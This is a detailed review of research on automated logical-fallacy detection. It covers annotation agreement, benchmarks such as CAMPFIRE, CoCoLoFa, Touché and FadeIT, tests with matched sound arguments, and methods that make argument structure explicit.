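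Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, tried to reduce disagreement by giving annotators stricter rules. They divided articles about COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and a train derailment in Ohio into clauses, and gave each of 25 fallacies a set of litmus tests. For a slippery slope, the annotator must find a starting event and a resulting event, and then check that the text presents both as intentional, the second as more extreme than the first, and the first as an indirect cause of the second. The researchers also avoided fallacies that require outside knowledge. They dropped the ordinary straw man, for example, because annotators would have to know what the opponent really thinks. (This also weakens the claim that the straw man is a clear-cut fallacy.)

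The rules helped. Three annotators trained in linguistics labelled 194 clauses, and each pair's agreement on whether a clause contained a fallacy had a kappa between 0.72 and 0.89. Kappa fell to between 0.47 and 0.72 when clauses that both members of a pair had judged free of fallacies were excluded. Each annotator's F1 for naming the right fallacy, measured against the final labels, was between 0.59 and 0.73. These F1 scores are probably a little high because the three annotators chose the final labels together.

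OpenAI's o1 scored 0.08 on the same measure and GPT-4o scored 0.05. These scores are weak evidence about current detectors, since both models date from 2024 and the test contained only 14 fallacies, of which o1 named three correctly. The errors are more informative. When o1 flagged a harmless clause, it had often found only one element of the fallacy, such as the word "blame" for scapegoating. It did better when the researchers made it list the required elements, but giving it examples did not help.

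Sceptics could fairly object that, with the litmus tests, annotators can agree that a clause has the pattern of a slippery slope without anyone checking whether the feared outcome is likely. The claim that a council will end up allowing hundreds of houses on protected land if it lets a developer build ten passes all three tests for a slippery slope, but it is a sensible warning if the council has given way like this twice before. Hahn and Oaksford, who cite real slippery slopes from legal history, judge such arguments by how likely the feared outcome is and how bad it would be. The three tests cover neither.

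Readers also interpret the same text differently, which matters for Williams's argument because a text misleads only through what its readers take from it. In *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media*, Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) studied 2,018 sentences from a Reddit forum for arguing about controversial topics. About five readers had rewritten each sentence to show what they took it to mean. The researchers used models to label the originals and the 9,851 rewritten versions for appeals to character (praising or attacking someone's credibility) and appeals to emotion.

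The label for character matched the original in 74% of the rewritten versions, and the label for emotion in 70%. Every reader's version matched the original on both labels in only 16% of cases. Readers differed most over sentences that praised someone or appealed to positive emotions. In one case, a writer described Juneteenth as a celebration of the "white spirit" and of white people's lack of racism. One reader rewrote this as a neutral statement about the role of white people in emancipation, and another called it bizarre. The researchers examined a sample of the mismatches by hand and found that readers' values and party loyalties were among the most common explanations.

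Some of the mismatch probably comes from the models' errors. On 100 items that two experts also labelled, the better model's F1 was 0.73 for character and 0.70 for emotion, and the experts agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. Errors on that scale would produce many mismatches even if every reader had understood the sentence identically. The study supports the conclusion that emotive sentences leave more room for interpretation, but it doesn't establish how much more.

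### What disagreement does to a score

Disagreement between experts limits how well any detector can score. One expert gave the tweet about the American study four labels and the other gave it three, with two in common. A detector that copied the first expert exactly would score an F1 of 1 against that expert and 0.57 against the other, an average of 0.79. The best single set of labels would be all five that either expert used, which averages 0.82. FadeIT, a contest that uses FAINA, averages scores over the two experts in this way, so part of the gap between a system's score and 1 comes from the experts' disagreement.

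Annotator disagreement also makes high scores harder to interpret. If three careful annotators reach only 0.73 on CAMPFIRE, a detector that scored 0.95 might have learned their labeling habits and could do worse against labels from three other people.

People can disagree about which fallacy an argument contains and still agree that it is bad. In CAMPFIRE, annotators agreed much more on whether a clause contained a fallacy than on which one it was. People could reasonably label the mayor text as *post hoc*, false cause or cherry picking, and a benchmark with one correct answer would count two of these labels as errors. But anyone who chose one of these labels for a good reason would want to see the same crime figures from the neighbouring cities.

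## Whether detectors can tell a fallacy from a sound argument

A detector that recognises appeals to authority will probably flag a climate argument that cites a talk-show host, but it also has to accept one that cites a climatologist. In a September 2026 study, Singh and colleagues found that standard benchmarks almost never test whether detectors accept sound arguments that resemble fallacies, and that detectors with good benchmark scores often fail such tests.

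### What the benchmarks leave out

Most fallacy benchmarks have a class for each type of fallacy and a "valid" or "none" class for everything else. Researchers calculate the false-positive rate on this last class. Singh and colleagues drew 183 samples of it from four benchmarks: CoCoLoFa, MAFALDA, a set of Reddit comments, and Argotario, which grew out of a game. Two annotators then sorted the samples.

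Only three of the samples were matched sound arguments. In Argotario, 39 of the 60 samples were questions, fragments or off-topic remarks rather than arguments. In CoCoLoFa, 28 of the 30 samples were genuine arguments, but they used schemes that don't correspond to any of the benchmark's eight fallacies.

A detector can score well on some benchmarks without judging any reasoning. If nearly every text in a benchmark that cites an authority does so fallaciously, the detector only has to recognize citations of authority. Its false-positive rate will be low because the benchmark contains almost no sound arguments from authority for it to misclassify.

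The errors on CoCoLoFa's own test set fit this account. When Singh and colleagues' ModernBERT classifier got a fallacious comment wrong, it labeled the comment "none" 77% of the time and as the wrong fallacy the other 23%. It distinguished the fallacies from one another fairly well but was worse at distinguishing them from comments without a fallacy.

### Matched and wrong-scheme arguments

Natural examples of matched sound arguments were too rare for a proper test, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write them. Given a fallacious comment, the model wrote a sound argument for the same conclusion, with the same argument scheme, about the same length and the same casual tone. It had to cite a real expert in the field when replacing an appeal to authority, and use an adequate sample instead of an anecdote when replacing a hasty generalisation. The researchers told it to write from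 scratch because an edited fallacy would keep many of the original words, and the classifier might react to those.

For each comment, Gemini also wrote a wrong-scheme argument on the same topic, using the scheme of a different fallacy. In an invented example, a comment says a city should ban leaf blowers because a famous actor hates them. The matched argument might cite an audiologist on hearing damage, while the wrong-scheme argument might cite a survey of several thousand residents.

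The comparison between fallacious and sound arguments is well designed because the same model wrote both in the same style. A classifier that reacted only to machine-written prose would treat them alike. One that reacted only to argument schemes would label the sound audiologist argument an appeal to authority and the sound survey argument a hasty generalisation.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the output and discarded 128 matched arguments, nearly all because they departed from the intended scheme. That left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa.

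ModernBERT flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own sound comments but 58.9% of the matched arguments. A version trained on the Reddit comments flagged 5.7% of Reddit's own sound comments but 62.0% of the matched arguments written for that collection. For RoBERTa, a similar but older model, the gap was also large, at about 51 percentage points.

The classifier gave 85.9% of the wrong-scheme arguments the name of the fallacy whose scheme they used, and only 0.4% (three of the 738) the name of the fallacy in the original comment. This showed that it was responding to the scheme. In the leaf-blower example, it would nearly always have identified the generalisation from a sample and labelled it hasty, whatever the size of the sample.

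The classifier flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments as fallacies. This is weaker evidence than the 58.9% result, despite the higher rate, because the automatic check did not test whether these arguments were sound. Three annotators reviewed 40 of them and judged 31 to be sound. The instructions also told Gemini to make the new scheme easy to recognise, which may have produced blunter arguments than people normally write.

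Three student volunteers, who had not seen the classifier's results, judged 67 of 72 matched arguments to be sound. Of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that the volunteers judged sound, the classifier flagged 30 (57%) as fallacious. Singh and colleagues also gathered 13 matched sound arguments written by people, and the classifier flagged seven. It flagged 21 of 110 arguments that used other schemes and five of 85 texts that weren't arguments. Thirteen arguments are far too few to establish the rate, but the classifier's tendency to flag matched arguments more often does not depend on machine-written text.

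The effect varied by fallacy and was weakest for appeals to nature and false dilemmas. On Argotario, the classifier flagged 79% of the matched arguments from authority but only 7% of the matched generalisations, a lower rate than for Argotario's ordinary sound texts (12%). Singh and colleagues warn that 58.9% does not estimate how a detector would perform in use, since a different generator would have produced a different figure. I read the 58.9% as a reason to distrust the 16.6%, not as a replacement for it.

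None of CoCoLoFa's eight fallacies is *post hoc* or false cause, so the study does not test the scheme that the mayor text uses.

The idea of testing detectors on matched pairs is a few years older. In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild* (2023), Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence wrote fourteen arguments by hand, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven argument schemes. According to Singh and colleagues, both trained classifiers and generative language models struggled to tell the sound arguments from the fallacious ones, and Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence attributed some of the failures to the models matching surface vocabulary. A set of fourteen arguments can reveal this weakness but is too small to measure it. The wrong-scheme comparison is new.

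### The same test on prompted language models

A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa might have picked up its habits from that training, so in August 2026 Singh and colleagues gave the same arguments to three language models without it. For these models, the first three columns come from the prompt listing the eight fallacies, and the last comes from the yes-or-no question.

| Model | Benchmark's sound comments flagged | Matched sound arguments flagged | Difference (points) | Difference with the yes-or-no question (points) |
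|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

All three models were sensitive to argument schemes. They labeled matched arguments with the original comment's fallacy between 25 and 46 percentage points more often than they did wrong-scheme arguments on the same topic. A model that wrongly flags an argument from an expert will unsurprisingly call it an appeal to authority, but a model that judged the reasoning well would rarely have flagged such arguments.

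The rise in false alarms was much less consistent across models and questions. It was modest for the two Claude models and absent for Qwen. When asked yes or no whether an argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the carefully written matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments.

Singh and colleagues think this is because ordinary comments mostly don't fit any of the eight names. A model that must pick from the list will often choose "none", while a model given a yes-or-no question can flag a comment for any flaw. That seems right, and it means the headline result applies mainly to trained classifiers and to models that have to name a fallacy. Many of the tools for readers, including Skeptik, require a name.

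Haiku 4.5 flagged more than half of the ordinary comments when choosing from the list, although the benchmark counts them all as sound. Some may contain faults that the people who wrote and labelled them overlooked, but that is unlikely to explain so many flags.

The results may also understate what current models can do, because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and allowed only a very short answer. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, made the fewest errors on the benchmark's sound comments and attached the scheme's fallacy to good arguments less often than Haiku 4.5 did. It still flagged more than a third of the matched arguments when it had to choose from the list.

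### Training on pairs

An earlier paper by the same first author, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), tried to fix this problem through training. Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of short arguments, each with one sound and one fallacious argument on much the same topic, with much the same structure and tone. Singh then added the pairs to CoCoLoFa and trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a small classifier by current standards, on the combined data. Because the wording within each pair is so similar, the model can't separate the two arguments by reacting to words such as "therefore".

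The test used 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases that often appear in fallacies, such as "experts say". The model trained on CoCoLoFa alone wrongly flagged 64% of the sound arguments, including one that cited studies of exercise and heart health as a reason to go to the gym more often. Adding three copies of the pairs to the training data lowered that rate to 26.7% and raised the share of fallacies the model caught from 84% to 95%.

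The F1 score on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose only from 86.2 to 86.6. Judged by this benchmark alone, the pairs would have seemed useless. This supports the later finding that the benchmark doesn't measure what matters.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Some of the fallacies in the pairs are absurd. One pair is about a man who hasn't eaten for 12 hours. In the sound version, the conclusion is that he is probably hungry, and in the fallacious version, it is that he must be a terrible guitar player. Misleading news is rarely so easy to recognize. The result also comes from a single training run, and Singh and colleagues did not include this model when they tested detectors on matched arguments.

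The improved model still flagged 40 sound arguments as fallacies. These included reasonable worries about who had funded a study, which it mistook for *ad hominem* attacks, and slippery-slope arguments supported by evidence. Boudry and other sceptics defend these uses of the patterns. The model also missed seven fallacies, including cases of *post hoc* reasoning.

Singh ran the same test on two older open-weight models from Meta, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told the model to classify the argument as "VALID", meaning logically sound, or "FALLACY", Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 9.3% of the sound arguments and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 18.7%. When the prompt instead asked "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", the rates were 54% and 74%. With four worked examples, the rates were 20.7% and 34%.

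Singh suggests that the models lean towards caution and flag confident claims unless told otherwise. A simpler explanation may be that asking whether an argument has a fallacy hints that it does. Both models found almost every fallacy under every prompt, so the wording mainly changed how many good arguments they wrongly flagged.

Singh concludes that the trained classifier is more dependable because it needs no prompt. This is a fair point for people who type their own questions into a chatbot, since they will probably ask the plain question. It is less convincing for a finished tool, whose developers choose the prompt once. With the better prompt, the small Llama model beat the trained classifier on every measure in the test.

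### When the wording gives the answer away

To avoid an easy benchmark, the organisers of Touché, the shared task with the Honda example, filled the "non-fallacy" class with Reddit arguments that resemble a particular fallacy without committing it, such as a legitimate appeal to an authority. Teams could use the original comments, versions that added only missing context from the thread, or "enhanced" versions that the organisers had rewritten knowing the correct labels.

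Touché (2026) published the results in July. The scores below are macro-F1 for deciding whether an argument is fallacious. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| System | Comments, at most with context added | Rewritten with knowledge of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 0.807 | 0.957 |
| RoBERTa-large (team Veritas) | 0.737 | 0.927 |
| Gemma 4 31B (team Helium) | 0.736 | no entry |
| Word-count models | no entry | 0.875 and 0.884 |
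| Organisers' language-model baseline | 0.460 | 0.438 |

The team grtsh had the best run on the comments, llm-court-01, and Seals-NLP had the best run on the rewritten versions. The results list does not include the names of the models behind these runs.

The Honda example shows why a score of 0.957 doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. In the original comment, the writer complains about two bad cars and calls the whole brand overrated. The rewritten comment adds that these two cars are "all the proof anyone needs" and that the writer's own experience settles the matter. Few people state a fallacy so plainly, but the rewriter knew the answer was "hasty generalisation" and made it explicit in the text.

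A detector can pick up such clues without following the argument. The word-count models represent each text by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and ignore almost everything about how the sentences fit together. They still reached about 0.88, though no model of this kind could work out whether two cars are enough evidence to judge a brand. So the scores on the rewritten comments mostly measure how recognisable the rewriting was.

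The 0.807 on the comments is more meaningful. The best run found 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments, which were chosen to be confusing. But the runner-up scored only 0.751, and many others were close to 0.73. The organisers' baseline, a language model, flagged 77% of both the fallacies and the sound arguments, so its flags were no help in telling them apart.

Naming a fallacy seems to have been easier than detecting one. The team that did best at naming, uzhcl-for-the-win, scored 0.859 when choosing among eight fallacies for arguments already known to be fallacious, where random guessing would score about 0.13. It scored 0.751 at detecting whether an argument contained a fallacy at all. Veritas's RoBERTa-large scored higher on detection (0.737) than on naming (0.661), but random guessing also scores higher on detection, and the model's naming result is better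 after adjusting for that.

Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained ModernBERT on Touché's sound arguments, which were picked because they resemble a fallacy. It wrongly flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of an ordinary collection of sound Reddit comments and 42.9% of the team's own matched arguments, which were written to use a fallacy's scheme properly. Touché's arguments are therefore a harder test than ordinary sound comments but an easier one than the matched arguments, though the comparison is rough because the three sets contain different arguments.

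The same experiment gives some evidence that rewording affects detection. ModernBERT flagged 24.6% of the sound comments in their raw form and 26.2% after the organisers had added context, a negligible change. It flagged 36.6% of the versions written with knowledge of the labels. The underlying arguments were the same and still sound, so this further rise of about ten points came from phrasing.

Conversely, writers could probably escape detection by avoiding the giveaway phrases. RoBERTa-large's drop from 0.927 on the rewritten comments to 0.737 on the less explicit ones suggests this. Neither result tests deliberate evasion, which would require people to reword a fallacy until a detector passes it and readers to confirm that it still misleads.

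### Which fallacies detectors find

The FadeIT contest, which uses the Italian tweets that two experts labelled separately, shows how much performance depends on the kind of fallacy. Systems had to list which of 20 fallacies each tweet contained. Ramponi and Tonelli ranked the systems by micro-F1, which pools every decision and so gives common fallacies the most weight. Team TiGRO won with 56.4 out of 100, using a system built on AlBERTo, a small Italian language model, and trained on both the whole-tweet labels and the marked passages.

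The best prompted model, from team UNICA, came fourth with 49.7. UNICA gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family a few labelled tweets similar to the one it had to judge. By macro-F1, which counts every fallacy equally, UNICA came first with 36.8 and TiGRO second with 33.4, because the prompted model did better on rare fallacies.

| Fallacy | TiGRO (AlBERTo, trained) | UNICA (OpenAI model, prompted) |
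|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | 75 | 64 |
| Loaded language | 71 | 73 |
| Slogan | 64 | 58 |
| Slippery slope | 25 | 48 |
| Causal oversimplification | 5 | 30 |
| Cherry picking | 11 | 6 |
| Circular reasoning | 0 | 0 |

Both systems were good at finding emotive wording and poor at finding faults in reasoning. Ramponi and Tonelli note that trained models struggle with rare labels because they have seen few examples, which surely explains part of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because the prompted model needed few examples and still failed on cherry picking, which depends on evidence that the tweet leaves out.

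The labels that best fit the mayor text were among the hardest to detect. No system in the contest scored above 30 on causal oversimplification or above 13 on cherry picking.

Other prompted models had the opposite fault of flagging too much. One run by team Label, using Google's Gemma 3 12B, found 68% of the labels, but only 28% of the labels it assigned were correct. Marking the exact passages, which a browser extension that underlines sentences must do, was harder still. A TiGRO system built on the multilingual model mmBERT had the best score, 42.1, on a measure that gave full credit only for the right fallacy.

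The experts' disagreement lowered every total, so the differences between fallacies are more telling.

### Whether a fallacy can persuade the detector

A language model must read a misleading text to judge it, and the text may influence the model. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that measures how often models abandon a correct answer after reading fallacious arguments against it.

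The dataset contains 1,952 questions with a definite answer, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. A model must first answer correctly (oxygen), then keep that answer when someone merely asserts a wrong one (silicon). If it does both, the researchers give it up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all based on one of ten fallacies, and repeat the question after each. A hasty generalisation, for example, might be that silicon must be the most abundant element in the crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. A model counts as resistant if it never switches to a wrong answer.

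Larger models resisted fallacious arguments more often. Averaged over all the fallacies, Llama 3.1 8B resisted in 60% of cases, the 70B version in 70% and the 405B version in 77%. The rates were 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84% for GPT-4 and 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Some models did much worse on particular fallacies. Llama 3.1 405B resisted only 29% of arguments that changed the meaning of a word partway through. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted only 39% of appeals to authority, compared with 71% for all fallacies on the same questions.

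Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2.

The experiment doesn't fully separate bad reasoning from false facts. To make the arguments persuasive, a language model added invented facts alongside true ones from Wikipedia. A model that changed its answer may have believed an invented fact, which is a failure of fact-checking rather than of reasoning. Comparing these arguments with well-reasoned ones that contain the same invented facts would separate the two kinds of failure. Shen and colleagues also tested only older models, in mid-2025, and larger models did better, so current ones may well be harder to fool.

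LoFa also differs from detection because the models had to answer a question and nobody warned them that the argument might be fallacious. A model that is looking for faults should be harder to mislead. But LoFa's questions had well-known answers that the models could use. When the text is about a new mayor's first year, the model may have no background knowledge to check it against.

### Political debates

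Fallacies are much rarer in real speech than in most benchmarks, where they often make up half the test. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a more natural mixture. The test data came from two US presidential debates in 2024, Donald Trump's with Joe Biden in June and with Kamala Harris in September. Two annotators went through the debates sentence by sentence, and the resulting test set had 229 fallacious sentences and 1,946 others, or about one fallacious sentence in ten.

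Systems could use the transcript, the audio or both. The organisers' baseline, a version of RoBERTa, had the best F1 for detection from text alone, at 0.277. Adding audio, processed with the speech model WavLM, raised its F1 to 0.285. The best competing team, which also used RoBERTa for text, reached 0.253. A program that flagged every sentence in the debates would score 0.19.

Naming the fallacy again went better than detecting one. Given sentences already known to be fallacious, Team NUST's system reached a macro-F1 of 0.486 across the contest's six categories, using RoBERTa and extra training examples written by GPT-4. That score isn't directly comparable with the detection score, but a tool for readers must detect a fallacy before it can name it, and detection was close to useless here.

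In one team's comparison on validation data, RoBERTa trained on debates reached an F1 of 0.339, while DeepSeek-R1 with no training examples reached 0.157. The team had to compress DeepSeek-R1 to fit its computers, so the result is weak evidence about how stronger models would perform.

The labels are open to question. One example of a false cause in the training material is "We won the Cold War because we invested and we went forward." Historians could disagree about whether this is true, and the sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning is bad. The annotators agreed only moderately, which also lowered the scores.

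A debate is an obvious place to check whether a detector treats the parties equally. But Mancini and colleagues give scores only for the debates as a whole, so we can't tell whether the systems wrongly flagged one side's sentences more often. Counting the flags for each candidate wouldn't answer this, because one candidate may have argued worse. A fair test would compare false-positive rates on sentences that both parties' supporters accept as sound, or give a detector the same argument twice with the party changed.

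### How often a flag is right

When fallacies are rare, even a moderate false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments are fallacious and a detector finds 90 of them. If it also flags 16.6% of the 900 sound arguments, as ModernBERT did on CoCoLoFa's own test, it raises 149 false alarms, and only 90 of its 239 flags (38%) are right. At 58.9%, the rate for matched arguments, it raises 530 false alarms, and only 15% of its flags are right.

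A real collection of texts would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of the sound arguments use a fallacy's scheme. If a fifth of them did, the detector would wrongly flag about 25% of the sound arguments, and 29% of its flags would be right. Few people know this proportion for the texts they want to check, so they can't use the benchmark figure to judge how far to trust a flag.

The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the detectors described above, again assuming that one argument in ten is fallacious.

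| Detector | Fallacies found | Sound arguments wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Touché run, without the label-aware rewrites | 78% | 17% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B, same test | 65% | 18% | 29% |
| DeBERTa trained on CoCoLoFa | 84% | 64% | 13% |
| DeBERTa with Singh's pairs added | 95% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "VALID or FALLACY" prompt | 98% | 9% | 54% |
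| Llama 3.1 8B, plain question | 99% | 54% | 17% |

Both tests behind these figures deliberately included sound arguments meant to confuse detectors, so the detectors would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday text. But fallacies may be rarer than one in ten there, which would make the flags less reliable. The best result here, 54%, comes from one prompt on 300 arguments.

The table also shows that finding more fallacies helps little when a detector wrongly flags many sound arguments. DeBERTa with the pairs finds nearly all the fallacies, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. For four in five flags to be right at this rate of fallacies, a detector that found 90% of them could wrongly flag only about 22 of the 900 sound arguments, or 2.5%. The lowest rate of wrongly flagged sound arguments in any of these tests on deliberately confusing arguments is 9.3%.

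## Whether making the argument's structure explicit improves detection

Many detectors respond to an argument's wording, or to the scheme it shares with good arguments, without identifying the faulty step. A person analysing the mayor text by hand finds that step by writing out the premise, the conclusion and the assumption between them. Several research groups have given language models similar help. To show that it works, they have to compare each model with and without it.

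The usual baseline is a plain prompt. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, gave seven models a text and a list of fallacies and asked which fallacy the text contained. With a single prompt, GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 79 out of 100 on Reddit comments, 50 on LOGIC's textbook examples and 20 on news and posts about COVID-19.

One prompt asked the model to extract the premises and conclusion, judge whether the premises entail the conclusion (guarantee its truth), and then name the fallacy. It ranked last of the seven ways of prompting, below even a bare list of fallacy names. Telling the model to think step by step ranked second.

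Pan and colleagues think the models concentrated on whether the premises entail the conclusion and paid too little attention to naming the fallacy. In about 12% of cases, the models gave a name that wasn't on the list or found no fallacy. This explanation is plausible. It also makes the result less discouraging, because readers care more about whether a conclusion follows than about the name of the mistake. But entailment is the wrong test for everyday arguments, since even good ones, such as an appeal to a real expert, rarely guarantee their conclusions.

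### Writing out the missing premise

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives models a task much closer to the manual procedure. Its dataset contains false health claims that cite a real scientific study as proof. The researchers collected 527 articles from the fact-checking site HealthFeedback, from which annotators reconstructed 184 arguments. Each argument has an accurate premise taken from the study, a false claim, and at least one fallacious premise needed to get from the study to the claim.

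One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

- Accurate premise: a study found that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus.
- Detail of the study: the researchers experimented on cell cultures and not on people.
- Missing premise: what works in cells works in a whole patient (fallacy of composition).
- Detail of the study: the virus was SARS-CoV-1, which is not the virus that causes COVID-19.
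- Missing premise: the two viruses respond to the drug in the same way (false equivalence).
- Conclusion: hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19.

The claim also replaces chloroquine with a related drug, which neither missing premise covers. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions include only the most important gaps.

For each gap in an argument, the model receives the claim, the accurate premise and the relevant detail of the study. It must write the missing premise and choose its fallacy from a list of nine. GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was right for 31.7% of the 363 gaps in the test set, compared with 22.3% for Llama 2 70B and 13.1% for random guessing. GPT-4 named at least one fallacy correctly in 57% of the arguments.

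The researchers also gave the models the missing premise as an annotator had written it, and asked only for the fallacy. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 73.8%. Naming the fallacy is evidently much easier once the premise is stated, but this is partly because the annotators wrote each premise to express one particular fallacy, which nearly gives away the label.

More than one premise can often fill the same gap in an argument. For example, a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines stop the body repairing its DNA cites a study of the virus's spike protein. The missing premise could be that the vaccine's spike protein behaves like the virus's, which is a false equivalence. It could also refer only to "the spike protein" without distinguishing the two, which is ambiguity. Glockner and colleagues accept either label.

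In a manual check of 240 of the models' answers, about 87% of GPT-4's premises bridged the gap when the prompt included the logical form of each fallacy, but only about half of its answers had both a suitable premise and the right label. For Llama 2, at most 23% of the premises were suitable. GPT-4 was therefore much better at stating the mistake than at labeling it, and a reader would learn more from its premise than from its label.

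This help made the task less realistic, because the models received the exact detail that exposes each gap, which the annotators had taken from a fact-checker's article. A system checking a claim on the day it appeared would have no such article. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) describes MissciPlus, a 2025 extension by Glockner's group that removes some of this help. A model must find the relevant passage in the original scientific paper before it can identify the fallacy.

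Poliakov and Shvai worked on the easier half of the original task, in which the model is given the missing premise and only has to classify it. Their program takes passages from the misused paper and has a language model write new fallacious premises based on them, each with a label. They then fine-tuned small models on these premises. Working on an ordinary laptop, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score by more than 35 points. The model was given the same argument structure before and after training, so the whole gain came from the extra examples.

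### Answering the critical questions

When a sound argument and a fallacy share a scheme, the answers to the scheme's critical questions should differ, so a detector could try to tell them apart by answering those questions. *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) does this in two stages. A classifier identifies the argument's scheme, then a second model answers yes or no to each of that scheme's critical questions. If any answer counts against the argument, the system treats the argument as potential misinformation and shows the question as the reason.

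To train and test such a system, an OpenAI model wrote 4,000 short arguments for and against 100 topics, using 20 schemes. Experts in argumentation kept the 3,566 that fitted the requested scheme, topic and side. For ten of the schemes, the experts also answered the critical questions and recorded evidence for their answers, producing 4,687 answers on 1,794 arguments.

The experts agreed fairly well on whether an argument fitted its scheme (kappa = 0.65), but only moderately on the answers to the questions (kappa = 0.42), even when "possibly yes" counted as "yes".

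Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's example shows why the answers are hard to agree on. The argument is that drivers need a licence and owning a gun is similar, so gun owners should have to pass a background check and receive training. This is an argument from analogy, and one of the questions for that scheme is whether differences between the two cases undermine the comparison. The answer in the example is yes, which makes the argument potential misinformation.

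This result is strange because any two things differ, and much of the gun debate is about whether the differences between cars and guns matter here. Dan Williams's objection to experts who sort content into "misleading" and "not misleading" applies fully. It would be more reasonable to show the reader that question and leave it open, as Walton's account suggests.

The framework also assumes that someone has already collected the background information, which is the hard part with the mayor text.

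Some systems have the model write the questions instead of taking them from a textbook. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) lists the faults earlier researchers found in such questions. Some were too general or unrelated to the text, and some brought in ideas the text never mentioned. Others contained bad reasoning or only tested comprehension, as "How much did crime rise?" would for the mayor text.

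### Connectives, patterns and checklists

Lei and Huang (2024) supply a rougher kind of structure in *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree*. They noticed that fallacious texts often use a connecting word to assert a relation that the content doesn't support. In one of their examples, "therefore" and "cause" link vaccinations to a rise in flu cases, although the only evidence in the text is that one followed the other.

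The program searches a text for connectives from a fixed list, which covers ten relations such as cause, condition, contrast and time. It builds a tree in which each connective is a branching point, with the two pieces of text it joins underneath. A piece that contains another connective branches again. The program then describes the tree to the language model in words, as a table of connectives and the pieces they join. It also converts the tree into a list of numbers that goes straight into the model, and training adjusts this conversion.

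In the mayor text, the program would probably find one connective, "after", and record that the rise in crime followed the mayor's arrival. The writer makes the causal step between the two sentences without a connective, so the tree would leave it out.

Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, had models work out the patterns of each fallacy from examples. Llama 3.3 70B explained why each text in LOGIC's training set was fallacious. For each type of fallacy, OpenAI's o4-mini then read the texts and explanations and condensed them into a few patterns. One pattern for the appeal to popularity is, roughly, that X must be true because many people believe it. Others include typical wording as well as logic. The researchers added these patterns to a prompt that asked for the name of the fallacy.

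In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) converted the descriptions of 232 fallacies into a checklist of simple yes-or-no questions, each with the answer that the fallacy requires. The model was supposed to go through the questions and return the first fallacy for which every answer matched.

A longer version added a graph of fallacies that models tend to confuse. For example, it links the accent fallacy, which changes a statement's meaning by stressing certain words, to quoting out of context. After finding a matching fallacy, the model had to check the fallacies linked to it before deciding.

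### Calculating a verdict from arguments

All of these methods leave the verdict to the language model, whereas Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) calculate it with a formula in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. They ask the model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and have it score each argument from 0 to 1. The claim also gets a starting score, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim. In a deeper version, each argument has one argument supporting it and one attacking it.

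If a claim has several supporters with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The attackers' combined strength, A, works in the same way, and either is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. With b as the claim's starting score, its final score is

- b + (1 − b)(S − A), if the support is at least as strong as the attack
- b − b(A − S), if the attack is stronger

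The system calls the claim true if the final score is above 0.5.

One published example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, scores 0.85. The attacking argument, that precise historical records are not available, scores 0.70. With a neutral starting score, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the claim narrowly counts as true.

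The published final score is 0.75, which the formula gives only if the starting score was about 0.71. Most of the final score therefore came from the model's confidence in the claim, and the two arguments together added about 0.04.

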